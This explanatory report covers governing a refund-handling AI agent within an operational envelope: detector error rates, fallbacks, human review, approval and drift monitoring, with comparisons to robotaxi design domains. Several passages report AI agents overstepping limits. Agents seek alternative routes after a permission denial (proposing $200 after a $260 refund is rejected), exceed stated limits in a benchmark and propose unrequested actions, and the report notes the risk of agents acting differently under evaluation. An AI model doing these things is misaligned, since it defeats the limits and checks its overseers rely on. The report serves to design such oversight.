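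### Examining proposed tool calls

The software can also wait until the agent proposes a tool call and compare the call with the request that led to it. A person or a judge model could then notice that a customer whose jacket doesn't suit him has not received the "wrong item". This comparison happens just before money moves, and an unusual message that leads only to an order lookup need not raise an alarm.

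The method cannot catch harmful advice, because giving advice requires no tool call.

Exact rules alone also miss many departures during longer tasks. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 web tasks, each with and without stated limits on what they could do. Mechanical checks found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of the runs with limits, depending on the model. A judge that read the full record of each run found 331 more, raising the range to 13.3% to 65.6%. Some of these may be the judge's own errors, but the mechanical checks alone probably missed a large share of the violations. The benchmark puts agents under pressure to reach a goal, so its rates are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would exceed its limits.

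### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when outside requests are rare. At the shop, only 2,400 of the 7,250 monthly alarms are correct, or one in three, because 5% of the 97,000 inside requests is more than 80% of the 3,000 outside ones. In general:

Share of alarms that are correct = s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + (1 − s)a]

The table applies this formula to the shop's traffic, including the rates that Rodrigues and Vas found on CLINC150:

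| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's detector: 20% missed, 5% false alarms | 2,400 | 4,850 | 33% |
| Same miss rate, 1% false alarms | 2,400 | 970 | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5: 14.4% missed, 3.5% false alarms | 2,568 | About 3,400 | 43% |
| RoBERTa: 41.9% missed, 0.24% false alarms | 1,743 | About 230 | 88% |

On CLINC150, where 18% of the test queries fell outside the envelope, about 84% of Claude Haiku's alarms were correct. If only 3% of queries fell outside it and the error rates stayed the same, 43% of the alarms would be correct. A supplier's claim that "84% of our alarms are correct" therefore means little unless the supplier also reports what share of its test queries fell outside the envelope.

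Larson and colleagues considered false alarms the less serious error, since the chatbot only asks the user to try again. This is reasonable when the customer only has to type another sentence, but less persuasive if each false alarm sends the customer to a queue for staff, who may stop reading alarms carefully when two out of three are wrong.

### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the shop chooses the score at which to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more outside requests and flags more inside ones. For one detector, the choices might look like this (illustrative figures):

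| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Outside requests missed | Failures on missed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 970 | 1,350 | 135 |
| 5% | 20% | 4,850 | 600 | 60 |
| 10% | 10% | 9,700 | 300 | 30 |

The shop cannot reach 1% false alarms with 20% misses by moving this threshold. That would take a better detector.

Going from the first row to the second adds 3,880 false alarms and prevents 75 failures, or about 52 false alarms for each failure prevented. Going from the second to the third adds about 162 for each. The owner can then decide whether preventing one failure justifies diverting that many ordinary requests. It probably doesn't if the failure is a wrongful $30 refund, but diverting even 162 may be worthwhile to prevent false reassurance about a recalled heater. The shop can therefore set a sensitive threshold for safety advice and a less sensitive one for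 refunds, where the $200 cap already limits the loss.

Developers should choose the thresholds on labelled messages that they did not use to build the detector, then measure the error rates on a third set. Otherwise, the reported rates will look better than the real ones. They need to repeat both steps after any change to the model behind the detector, because the same score may no longer mean the same thing.

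Combining detectors involves a similar choice. If any one of three detectors could divert a request, and each had a 5% false-alarm rate and made independent errors, together they would divert about 14% of inside requests. Requiring two to agree would reduce false alarms but let more outside requests through.

### Checking every turn of a conversation

The shop's 5% is a rate per request, but a request can take many messages to settle and the scope can change with any of them. Suppose the detector checks each of ten customer messages, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation that stays wholly inside the envelope is:

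1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With a 1% rate per message, the rate for the whole conversation would be about 10%. To keep it at 5%, the shop would need about 0.5% per message.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. If a customer's dry humour triggers one false alarm, it will probably trigger another, so the false alarms will be concentrated in fewer conversations and the true figure will be below 40%. The shop can only measure that figure by testing complete conversations. Checking only the first message would avoid the problem but miss any later change of scope.

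Repeated checks also give the detector more chances to catch a request outside the envelope, which helps when the agent needs several messages before it can pay a refund. But if the agent answers a dangerous question immediately, further checks can't help because the customer has already read the answer.

### Finding the requests that raise no alarm

Reviewing alarms lets the shop find false alarms, but not the requests outside the envelope that the detector missed. A detector that stopped working entirely would raise no alarms, which could look like a month without any such requests. To find misses, reviewers have to read a random sample of the conversations the detector let through, without seeing its scores.

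At the shop, the detector passes 92,750 requests a month, of which 600 are outside the envelope. A sample of 1,000 passed requests would contain six or seven of these. If reviewers find six, that suggests about 556 misses a month, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 200 to 1,200. If the review of alarms has confirmed 2,400 correct alarms, the miss rate could be anywhere from 8% to 34%. A sample of 5,000 with 32 misses would narrow this to roughly 14% to 26%.

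Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by focusing on requests where misses are likely, such as those that scored just below the threshold, those from conversations that ended in a complaint, and refunds where the stated reason doesn't match the warehouse record. Suppose 5,000 of the passed requests scored just below the threshold, and reviewers read 500 of them and find 40 misses. They read another 500 from the remaining 87,750 and find one. Each miss in the first group represents 10 requests, and the one in the second represents 175.5, so the estimate is 40 × 10 + 1 × 175.5, or about 576 a month. Without these weights, 41 misses in 1,000 would give an estimate of about 3,800 a month, more than all the outside requests the shop receives.

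The estimate still depends heavily on the single miss in the second group, and misses in that group matter most for improving the detector. A request that scored just below the threshold was nearly caught, but one that scored as plainly inside the envelope, such as a calm and well-written claim for a lost gift card, may be of a kind that the detector cannot recognise at any sensible threshold.

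## What the agent does when it leaves the envelope

Each month the shop's detector diverts 7,250 requests, and the refund tool rejects other calls when the agent is partway through a case. The shop has to choose a fallback for both situations in advance. In driving, the fallback needs as much planning as normal operation, because a car can leave its ODD at 70 mph.

### How vehicles fall back

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) describes two responses when a vehicle no longer meets the conditions of its ODD. The vehicle can continue in a reduced way or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as braking and pulling over. That manoeuvre should end in a minimal risk condition, such as standing on the hard shoulder.

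Designers have to choose between these responses early. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that a car that must keep driving after a fault may need different hardware from one that only has to stop. Similarly, the shop's agent can keep answering order questions during a payment failure only if order lookup works without the payment system.

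A stopped car isn't always safe. In spring 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan after what police called a system malfunction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. A screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries.

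Stopping suddenly can also hurt people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation in which sudden braking was the most common cause of injury among test drivers. A stop that is safe at first may also become unsafe. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that some stood still until their batteries ran out.

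A fallback that works for one car can fail when hundreds need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights. The cars can treat such an intersection as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which may have made it harder for staff to answer the requests.

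### Why a person may fail to take over

A Level 2 system relies on the driver as its fallback, but as the Autopilot crashes showed, the driver may not be paying attention. If a distracted driver needs six seconds (an illustrative figure) to look up, understand the situation and start braking, a car at 70 mph travels almost 190 metres in that time. A Level 4 system therefore has to reach a minimal risk condition without depending on an immediate human response.

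Attentive people also need practice. Hans and colleagues studied trained drivers operating cars remotely on public roads in Las Vegas. The distance they covered per minute rose mainly over their first 300 km and levelled off after about 400 km, while more experience, up to 600 km, was associated with better vehicle control. Someone who takes over only in rare emergencies would need a long time to gain that much practice. A remote helper can also give a bad instruction. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), citing the NTSB, reports that one told a robotaxi to pass a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

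A handover suits the shop better than it suits a moving car, because a customer with a torn jacket can wait an hour for an employee. But a customer whose heater is smoking can't wait. For that case, staff should write a fixed message in advance that tells the customer to stop using the heater, and the software should send it immediately.

### Options for an agent halfway through a task

For the shop's agent, a minimal risk condition is a state in which it makes no further changes, the records agree with each other, the customer knows what has happened and a named person has any unfinished work. It can get there in several ways:

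| Response | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The request is prohibited and the agent has changed nothing | The agent tries another route to the same result |
| Ask a clarifying question | One missing fact would settle the scope | The question reveals which answer leads to a refund |
| Do the inside part only | The parts don't depend on each other | The customer wanted both parts or neither |
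| Continue with read-only access | The customer still needs information | The agent can still give bad advice or disclose data |
| Hand over to a person | The case needs judgement or more authority | The queue is too long, or the employee lacks the history |
| Stop and reverse completed steps | The steps make sense only together | Someone has already acted on a step, or the reversal fails |

When the software refuses a call, it also has to stop the agent from attempting the same task another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for alternative paths after a user denies them permission. If the shop's tool rejected a $260 refund, the agent might propose $200 instead, which would pass and leave the customer $60 short. The software should withdraw the refund tool for that claim after the first rejection.

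The wording of a clarifying question matters too. "Was it damaged when it arrived?" suggests the answer that gets a refund, while "When did you first notice the damage?" doesn't.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) illustrates two forms of handover with Amazon's platform for building agents. In "user confirmation", a person approves a proposed action. In "return of control", the person can change the action's details or add information before it runs. Return of control is better for most requests outside the envelope, because the agent's proposal may be wrong.

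### A cancelled order and a refund above the limit

Suppose the shop gives the agent a third tool, which cancels orders that haven't left the warehouse, and extends the envelope to cover cancellations and their refunds. A customer asks to cancel a $260 coffee machine. The agent cancels the order and then proposes the refund, which the refund tool rejects because it exceeds $200. The customer now has neither the machine nor the money. The agent has left this state behind (all details are illustrative):

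| State | Can the shop reverse it? |
|---|---|
| The order is cancelled | Yes, while the machine is in stock |
| The machine is back on sale | Yes, until somebody else buys it |
| The customer has lost a one-day sale price | Only if an employee restores it by hand |
| An automatic email has confirmed the cancellation | No, but the shop can send a correction |
| The shop still holds the $260 | There is nothing to reverse, and the shop owes the refund |

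The better fallback is to leave the order cancelled, block further refund attempts by the agent and give the case to an employee with a deadline for handling it. Reversing the cancellation would be a mistake, because the customer asked for the order to be cancelled.

The customer could receive this message: "We have cancelled your order for the coffee machine. I can't pay a refund of this size, so a colleague will handle the $260 and write to you by 5 p.m. tomorrow." The message must not say that the refund is on its way, and it should promise a time only if the shop can meet it.

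The employee should receive:

- the decision to make, which is whether to pay $260 to the original payment method
- the limit that stopped the agent
- every change the agent made, and the step it didn't complete
- the conversation and the order record
- what the agent promised the customer, and by when

The description should state the action's effects in plain words. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. An employee can judge "Pays the customer $260 for an order that we have already cancelled" more easily than a line of code.

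### Scope checks before irreversible steps

The agent could have avoided this situation. It had the price before it cancelled the order, so the software could have checked the refund limit then and handed over the whole request before changing anything.

More generally, a task gets stuck when a check fails after a step that the shop can't undo. If the remaining checks fail independently with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, then:

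P(stuck) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Suppose an agent handling cancellations checks its limits after an irreversible step. If 4% of cancellations exceed the limit per claim and 1% exceed the limit per account, about 5% get stuck. If no checks remain after that step, none get stuck. All scope checks should therefore come before the first irreversible step. The World Economic Forum also recommends stricter limits for irreversible actions.

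For the coffee machine, the software could work in this order:

1. Look up the order without changing anything.
2. Check every limit that applies to the whole task, including the refund.
3. Put the order on hold, which the shop can undo.
4. Lock the refund record and repeat any check whose result may have changed.
5. Pay the refund.
6. Cancel the order, and repeat this step if the connection fails.

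The hold stops the warehouse from sending the machine if the last step takes several attempts. The shop still needs a handover for failures that appear late, such as a payment company rejecting a refund because the customer has closed the account.

The same rule applies to safety advice. The software has to check the draft before sending it, even though the customer waits slightly longer.

### A safety argument for leaving the envelope

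An approver needs a reason to believe that these responses will work together. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, develop such an argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The trucks' ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The researchers consider exits inevitable, because nobody can fully specify an open road in advance. Their top claim, G1, is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three claims support it:

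- **G1.1:** The system correctly determines the conditions that matter, such as road type and snowfall.
- **G1.2:** It compares them with the permitted conditions and classifies an exit as an exit.
- **G1.3:** Once it has classified an exit, it carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre.

This split helps engineers find out why a truck kept driving in heavy snow. The sensors may have reported light snow (G1.1), the software may have compared a correct reading with the wrong limit (G1.2), or it may have recognised that the truck had left the envelope and failed to act (G1.3). The general template that Loba and colleagues started from had no equivalent of G1.3. They added it for the trucks and concluded that the template itself needed correcting.

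They also propose indicators to monitor during operation, such as the rate at which the system misses heavy snowfall and the share of manoeuvres that reach a minimal risk condition. When an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause and may then revise the threshold, narrow the ODD, change the sensors or improve the manoeuvre. The case study offers a way to organise evidence, but it contains no measurements and so provides no evidence that the trucks are safe.

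G1.3 also depends heavily on how the developer defines a minimal risk condition. If any stop counts, a car stranded in the middle lane of a ring road is a success. The shop's version therefore adds a fourth claim about the state left behind:

| Claim | Evidence before release | Indicator in operation |
|---|---|---|
| G1: The agent causes no unreasonable risk when a request leaves the envelope | The four claims below | Serious incidents after an exit |
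| G1.1: The software correctly determines each attribute, such as task and amount | Labelled test requests | Miss rate in reviewed samples |
| G1.2: It classifies every broken limit as an exit | Pairs of requests at each limit | Completed actions that broke a recorded limit |
| G1.3: Every classified exit triggers the assigned response, which then finishes | Tests with failed tools and lost connections | Share of responses that finished |
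| G1.4: The resulting state is acceptable until someone settles the case | Tests of half-finished tasks | Share of cases settled by the promised time |

The detector misses some requests outside the envelope, so the shop has to argue that other limits keep the consequences of those misses acceptable. This is easier to argue for refunds than for safety advice.

### The cost of the fallback

If an employee spends six minutes on each of the 7,250 diverted requests, the fallback takes 725 staff hours a month, or about five full-time employees working 140 hours each.

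If the staff get 1% of these cases wrong, they add about 73 failures. Including this missing term in the failure formula raises the monthly total from 152 to about 225. Without a detector the total would be about 397, so the fallback prevents roughly 172 failures and takes about four staff hours for each one prevented.

Including staff errors also changes the choice of detector threshold. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, the results are:

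| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Staff hours | Failures by the agent | Failures by staff | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 262 | 231 | 26 | 257 |
| 5% | 20% | 725 | 152 | 73 | 225 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,240 | 117 | 124 | 241 |

The most sensitive setting leads to more failures than the middle one, because staff make more mistakes on the extra cases than the agent would have. If the heavier workload also raised their error rate to 1.5%, the total in the last row would be about 303.

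Monthly averages also hide surges. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, the shop diverts about 40 to staff every four hours, which takes four hours of staff time. If the payment system failed for four hours and a quarter of all requests concerned refunds, handing those requests to staff would add about 14 hours of work, and staff might be unable to pay the refunds either. The software should instead record the claims, tell customers about the delay and process the claims when the system recovers. Waymo made a similar change after the power cut. It began giving its cars information about outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

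### How well people supervise agents

The assumed 1% error rate holds only if staff notice what is wrong with a case. They may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would catch few of these mistakes.

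In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the work beyond running the required tests, but their checks were often too general to help, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In one billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. The shop can therefore give staff a specific question for each type of exit, such as "Does the warehouse record support the customer's reason?"

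Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. But vigilance may fade quickly after an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came between the two. Those 11 cases involved just six people, so this is weak evidence.

People also approve actions they never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones. When a model filtered the requests first, participants allowed 46%. Participants who had written their own rules allowed 67% of the overreaching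 actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions.

Some of these approvals probably reflect preference more than inattention. Among participants who reviewed every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about their travels. The simulation also involved no real money or data, but it still suggests that asking a person to approve an action is a much weaker limit than having the tool reject it.

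People seem to miss more of an agent's dangerous commands as a session gets longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe actions, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. According to Hyrax's second-hand account of Anthropic's tests, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automated classifier caught 89% overall. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, since it was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval.

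These studies mostly concern people who approve an agent's work. Employees who settle a refund themselves from the order record may make fewer such mistakes, which is a reason to have them spend six minutes on a case instead of ten seconds approving the agent's work. They could still become careless, since most of the cases they receive are false alarms.

The World Economic Forum recommends rotating reviewers and giving them practice cases with known answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers shouldn't benefit from the output they approve, so the shop shouldn't pay staff by the number of cases they close. To test whether these measures help, the shop could mix 50 invented cases with known errors into the queue each month. If staff caught 20, the catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 54%. The shop would need several months of results,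 or more planted cases, to detect a modest improvement.

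## Approving, widening and withdrawing approval

The shop now estimates about 152 failures a month by the agent and 73 by the staff who handle diverted requests. The chief operating officer, as approver, must decide whether to accept these failures. The total of 225 depends on how reviewers labelled requests, which version the developers tested and how well the fallback works, so the approver should check those first.

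### The approver's questions

The order matters, because a bad answer to an early question weakens the evidence for later ones.

1. **Can reviewers apply the boundary consistently?** In the shop's first trial, two reviewers agreed on only 12 of the 28 requests that either of them marked as outside. On that evidence the approver should refuse, since none of the error rates would mean much. If the disputes concern one type of request, such as compensation for late delivery, the owner can narrow the envelope to exclude it and have reviewers label a new sample.
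2. **Is each limit enforced or only observed?** A program enforces the $200 cap by blocking the payment. Staff only observe whether the agent served the right person, by reading a sample of conversations afterwards. The approver can accept observation, on condition that the sampling continues, where the loss is small or the shop can reverse it. The ban on safety advice guards against injury, so it needs more. The approver could narrow the agent's output to replies that staff wrote in advance, with blanks for details such as a delivery date. The agent would sound stiffer, but it could not tell anyone that a heater is safe.
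3. **How much real traffic falls outside?** If the shop has tested only invented messages, nobody knows. The approver can then allow a trial in which staff take every decision. If the share is known and high, the answer depends on how the shop recognises those requests. Exact checks can divert a large share reliably. If the shop relies on a language detector that misses 20% of them, the approver should probably refuse.
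4. **Does the evidence match the released version?** Suppose the developers reworded the instructions on Friday to make the agent more polite. The 3,000 tests from the week before describe a different agent, and the approver should refuse until the developers repeat them.
5. **Can the fallback carry the load?** The detector diverts 7,250 requests a month, which take 725 staff hours. With three employees working 140 hours each, the backlog would grow by about 3,000 cases a month. Narrowing would make this worse by sending them more work. The approver could instead approve the agent for a small share of customers while the existing support team serves the rest.

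A condition of approval needs a number and a consequence, so that the owner knows what to do. For example, it could require the owner to label 2,000 live messages a month and withdraw the refund tool if 80 or more fall outside the operational design domain. "Monitor the outside share closely" is too vague because it doesn't commit anyone to a specific action.

### How narrowing can add failures

Narrowing an envelope can increase the number of failures, even though it looks cautious. In an illustrative case, the approver cuts the refund limit from $200 to $50. Claims between those amounts make up 7% of traffic, so the share of requests outside the envelope rises from 3% to 10%. The requests still inside are easier, and their failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%.

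The result depends on who or what catches the newly excluded claims. The developers might change the written envelope but leave the refund tool's limit at $200, so the language detector would have to catch all of those claims. It would have trouble with "My jacket arrived torn", which mentions no price. A program could instead read the amount and divert every claim above $50.

| Per month | $200 limit | $50 limit, language detector only | $50 limit, exact amount check |
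|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's failures inside | 92 | 43 | 43 |
| Agent's failures outside | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| **Agent's total** | **152** | **243** | **103** |
| Requests diverted | 7,250 | 12,500 | 13,900 |
| Failures by staff | 73 | 125 | 139 |
| **Total with fallback** | **225** | **368** | **242** |

The table assumes that:

- the shop still receives 100,000 requests
- the language detector still misses 20% of the outside requests it has to catch and diverts 5% of inside ones
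- the amount check catches all of the newly excluded 7% without false alarms
- the agent still fails on 10% of the outside requests it handles
- staff get 1% of diverted cases wrong.

The most doubtful assumption is that the outside failure rate stays at 10% after narrowing. The two inside failure rates imply that the agent failed on only about 0.74% of the newly excluded claims before the narrowing. If it kept failing on them at that rate, its total with the language detector alone would be about 113, not 243. A rate of 10% is more plausible if the developers also remove the instructions for larger claims, so that the agent has to improvise when one gets through. The shop should therefore measure the outside failure rate again after narrowing.

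Even with the exact check, the total number of failures, including those of the fallback, rises from 225 to 242 because staff get 1% of the excluded claims wrong, slightly more than the agent did. Narrowing reduces the number of failures only if the fallback handles the excluded requests better than the agent does.

The approver might still choose the lower limit to reduce the cost of each failure. With an enforced $50 cap, 60 wrongful refunds would cost at most $3,000, compared with $12,000 at $200, but staff hours would rise from 725 to 1,390.

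### Envelopes drawn to flatter the claim

With only the $50 limit and the language detector, the shop could truthfully announce that it had halved its failure rate inside the envelope, even though the agent would cause about 60% more failures. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, because the owner who makes the claim also chooses where it applies. An owner could push the failure rate inside the envelope close to zero by excluding everything except "Where is my parcel?"

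An owner can lower the reported failure rate by narrowing the domain, so the usual remedy is to require the owner to also report the share of requests that fall outside it. A 0.1% failure rate inside the domain with 3% of requests outside is a different claim from a 0.05% failure rate with 10% outside, and a reader who sees both figures will ask what happens to the 10%. Reporting both also exposes the opposite trick of defining the task as vaguely as "customer queries", which would reduce the share outside to zero but raise the failure rate inside.

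Reporting the pair doesn't fully answer the objection, because it leaves out the miss rate and the fallback. The shop should also report total failures per 100,000 requests received, including failures by staff. That total stays the same if the owner only redraws the boundary on paper. The shop must count requests before any filter, or it could improve the total by hiding the chat window from customers who paid with a gift card.

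A narrow operational design domain is not dishonest in itself. A new agent should probably have one, provided the shop publishes the share of customers' requests that the agent leaves to somebody else.

### Approval through phase gates

The World Economic Forum divides approval into three successive phase gates, tied to the seven sections of its authorisation profile. A team that does not meet a gate's criteria returns to the earlier steps. At the shop, the procedure would work as follows.

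**Design gate.** The team completes the sections on scope, context and authority, and designs the controls and tests. The head of customer service, as deployment owner, and the chief operating officer, as risk owner, must both approve the draft. They check that the planned system can technically enforce every limit on the agent's authority, and that they have settled what evidence they will require for release. If only a language model enforced the ban on safety advice, the ban would fail the first check, and the shop would learn this before paying anyone to build the agent.

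**Release gate.** The developers build the controls and test the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the system where it cannot do anything irreversible. The owners then check that:

- nobody can bypass the controls in normal operation
- the results meet the thresholds, hold up when repeated and belong to the version awaiting release
- monitoring and incident handling are running
- staff have practised pausing the agent, revoking its access and undoing its work.

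The Forum also wants the tests to account for deceptive behaviour, in which an agent acts differently when it is being evaluated. Once the owners have signed, the agent starts with conservative settings.

The **operating gate** has no end date. The shop must be able to reconstruct any refund from request to payment. It must also record every material change as a new version of the profile and hold its reviews on schedule. The agent gets more authority only with new evidence and new signatures.

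The procedure assigns responsibility well. For example, the organisation must decide in advance what happens if the operations owner and the risk owner disagree, as they might over whether to launch before Christmas. But the Forum leaves the numerical thresholds to each organisation, and its profile has no entry for the outside share or for agreement between reviewers. The shop would have to add both to the evidence section and also track the outside share in the monitoring section.

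### What ends an approval

The approver accepted a particular agent, serving particular users with a particular mix of requests. A change in any of these can make the evidence out of date:

| Change | Example at the shop | Evidence in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier releases a new model | All tests of the agent, and of any detector that uses the same model | Keep the old version until the tests are complete |
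| Prompt | New instructions for holiday returns | Tests of the agent | Repeat the tests before release |
| Tool | The agent can cancel orders | Limits, order of steps, fallback | Seek new approval |
| User group | Businesses that order in bulk | Request mix, outside share, failure rates | Approve the new group separately |
| Language | Spanish | Detector rates, tests, reviewers' agreement | Approve the new language separately |
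| Request mix | More gift-card orders | Inside failure rate | Re-weight old results and test weak cells |
| Incident | The agent calls a recalled heater safe | Depends on the cause | Withdraw the affected task and investigate |

The World Economic Forum lists similar triggers for re-authorisation, including incidents, drift, and changes in scope, context, tools or authority. It leaves the team to judge whether replacing the model or editing the prompt requires new evidence and approval. The shop should be stricter, because a new model can change every failure rate even if the agent's mandate stays the same.

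A supplier may also alter a model without changing its name, in which case the shop's version check still passes. To catch this, the shop could test the agent every night on the same 200 requests, all of which the approved version handles reliably. If a change made the agent fail on 1% of such requests, a single run would have about an 87% chance of showing at least one failure. A change that caused fewer failures could easily go unnoticed for several nights.

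The approver also has to define in advance what counts as an incident. One wrongful $30 refund doesn't count, because the approver accepted about 152 failures a month. A false assurance about safety or the disclosure of a stranger's address does count. A $201 refund also counts, because it proves that the refund tool doesn't enforce the $200 cap the approval relied on.

When an approval ends permanently, the World Economic Forum recommends treating the agent's retirement as a controlled change. The shop would disable the agent's tools, delete its credentials and assign its unfinished cases to named employees. If the shop only closed the chat window, an automated retry could still pay a refund the next day.

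### A test for a rising outside share

Changes in what customers ask are harder to notice than a new tool, because nobody at the shop decides to make them. Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem that an agent's guarantees weaken under such drift. The shop can at least test whether the share of requests outside the operational design domain has risen above the level the approver accepted.

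Each month, reviewers label a random sample of n = 2,000 messages, drawn before the detector diverts any. If ŝ is the share they find outside and s₀ is the approved share, the test statistic is:

z = (ŝ − s₀) / √(s₀(1 − s₀) / n)

At the approved share of 3%, reviewers would expect to find about 60 outside messages in a sample of 2,000. If they find 80, or 4%, then z = 0.01 / √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000), or about 2.6. If the true share were still 3%, a sample would contain 80 or more less than 1% of the time. The owner should therefore treat the rise as real and reopen the approval. At 4%, the agent would cause about 80 outside failures a month instead of 60.

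A trigger of 80 would produce a false alarm in roughly one year in twelve. In any one month, it would catch a rise to 5% about 98% of the time, but a rise to 4% only about half the time.

The test treats 3% as a ceiling set by the approver. A test of whether the share has changed since the first sample must also allow for chance in that sample. Comparing 80 in 2,000 with the original 60 in 2,000 gives a z of only about 1.7, which is much weaker evidence.

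A count of the detector's alarms can't replace the sample, because it leaves out the requests that the detector misses.

The mix of requests inside the envelope can change too. In the earlier example, gift-card orders make up 2% of inside requests and account for nearly all inside failures. If their share grew to 6% after Christmas, the inside failure rate would triple to 0.3%, and the agent would cause about 276 inside failures a month instead of 92. The share of requests outside the envelope would stay the same. The shop can see this change in its payment records without any labelling, so it can check for it every day.

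### Widening in stages

Automated-driving companies often widen an ODD gradually. *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025), from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, explains why. Starting with a small ODD limits the initial risk and lets a company begin service sooner, and expanding it later lets the company reach more customers. Repeating the entire safety analysis for each expansion would be expensive.

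One of the institute's examples is an automated vehicle that carries goods inside a logistics warehouse. The owner now wants it to drive on a public road to a building nearby. The institute's method works roughly like this:

1. Engineers link each safety requirement to the features of the surroundings on which it depends.
2. They describe the old and new surroundings with shared abstract concepts, such as "humans at risk", which could cover both warehouse workers and pedestrians.
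3. A program compares the two descriptions and lists the requirements that need attention.

The engineers can then concentrate on what has changed. In this example the law changes too, because machinery rules apply in the warehouse and road traffic rules apply outside. Fraunhofer IESE refined the method in projects with industry, but its account gives no figures for the work saved or for hazards the program overlooked. A missing link between a requirement and its surroundings would hide the kind of problem the engineers are looking for.

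The shop could use the same method to add order cancellations. The checks on the customer's login and account carry over. The shop would need to review the refund limits, because refunds for cancelled orders count towards the $400 total. It would also need to review the detector and the catalogue of tasks, because "I don't want it any more" could mean a cancellation or a return.

The size of each stage determines how quickly the shop gathers evidence. Suppose customers make 2,000 cancellation requests a month. By the rule of three, the shop needs 3,000 requests without a failure to support a failure rate of no more than 0.1%. If it offers the new task to 5% of customers, it sees 100 requests a month and needs two and a half years. If it includes all customers but has staff approve each cancellation, it needs about six weeks. That evidence covers the agent's proposals but not how it behaves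 without staff approval, so a stage with a limited share of customers should still follow.

Success at one stage can also be a poor guide to the next. A year of honest claims under a $200 limit is weak evidence that a $1,000 limit is safe, because the higher limit would attract people who didn't think $200 was worth a false claim. The shop should therefore widen one limit at a time and keep the previous version ready, so that the approver can withdraw the latest change without stopping the whole agent.

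### Counterparts in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses three concepts that resemble parts of this procedure:

- **Intended purpose** is the use for which the provider intends a system, including its context and conditions. It is the closest legal equivalent of the envelope. It also draws on sales material, so a supplier that advertises an agent for "any customer question" cannot rely only on the narrower wording in its manual.
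- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess these risks too. By the same logic, the shop cannot drop heater questions from its risk assessment just because the envelope prohibits them.
- **Substantial modification** is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For a high-risk system, it requires a new assessment. A provider therefore has a reason to plan its stages of widening in advance.

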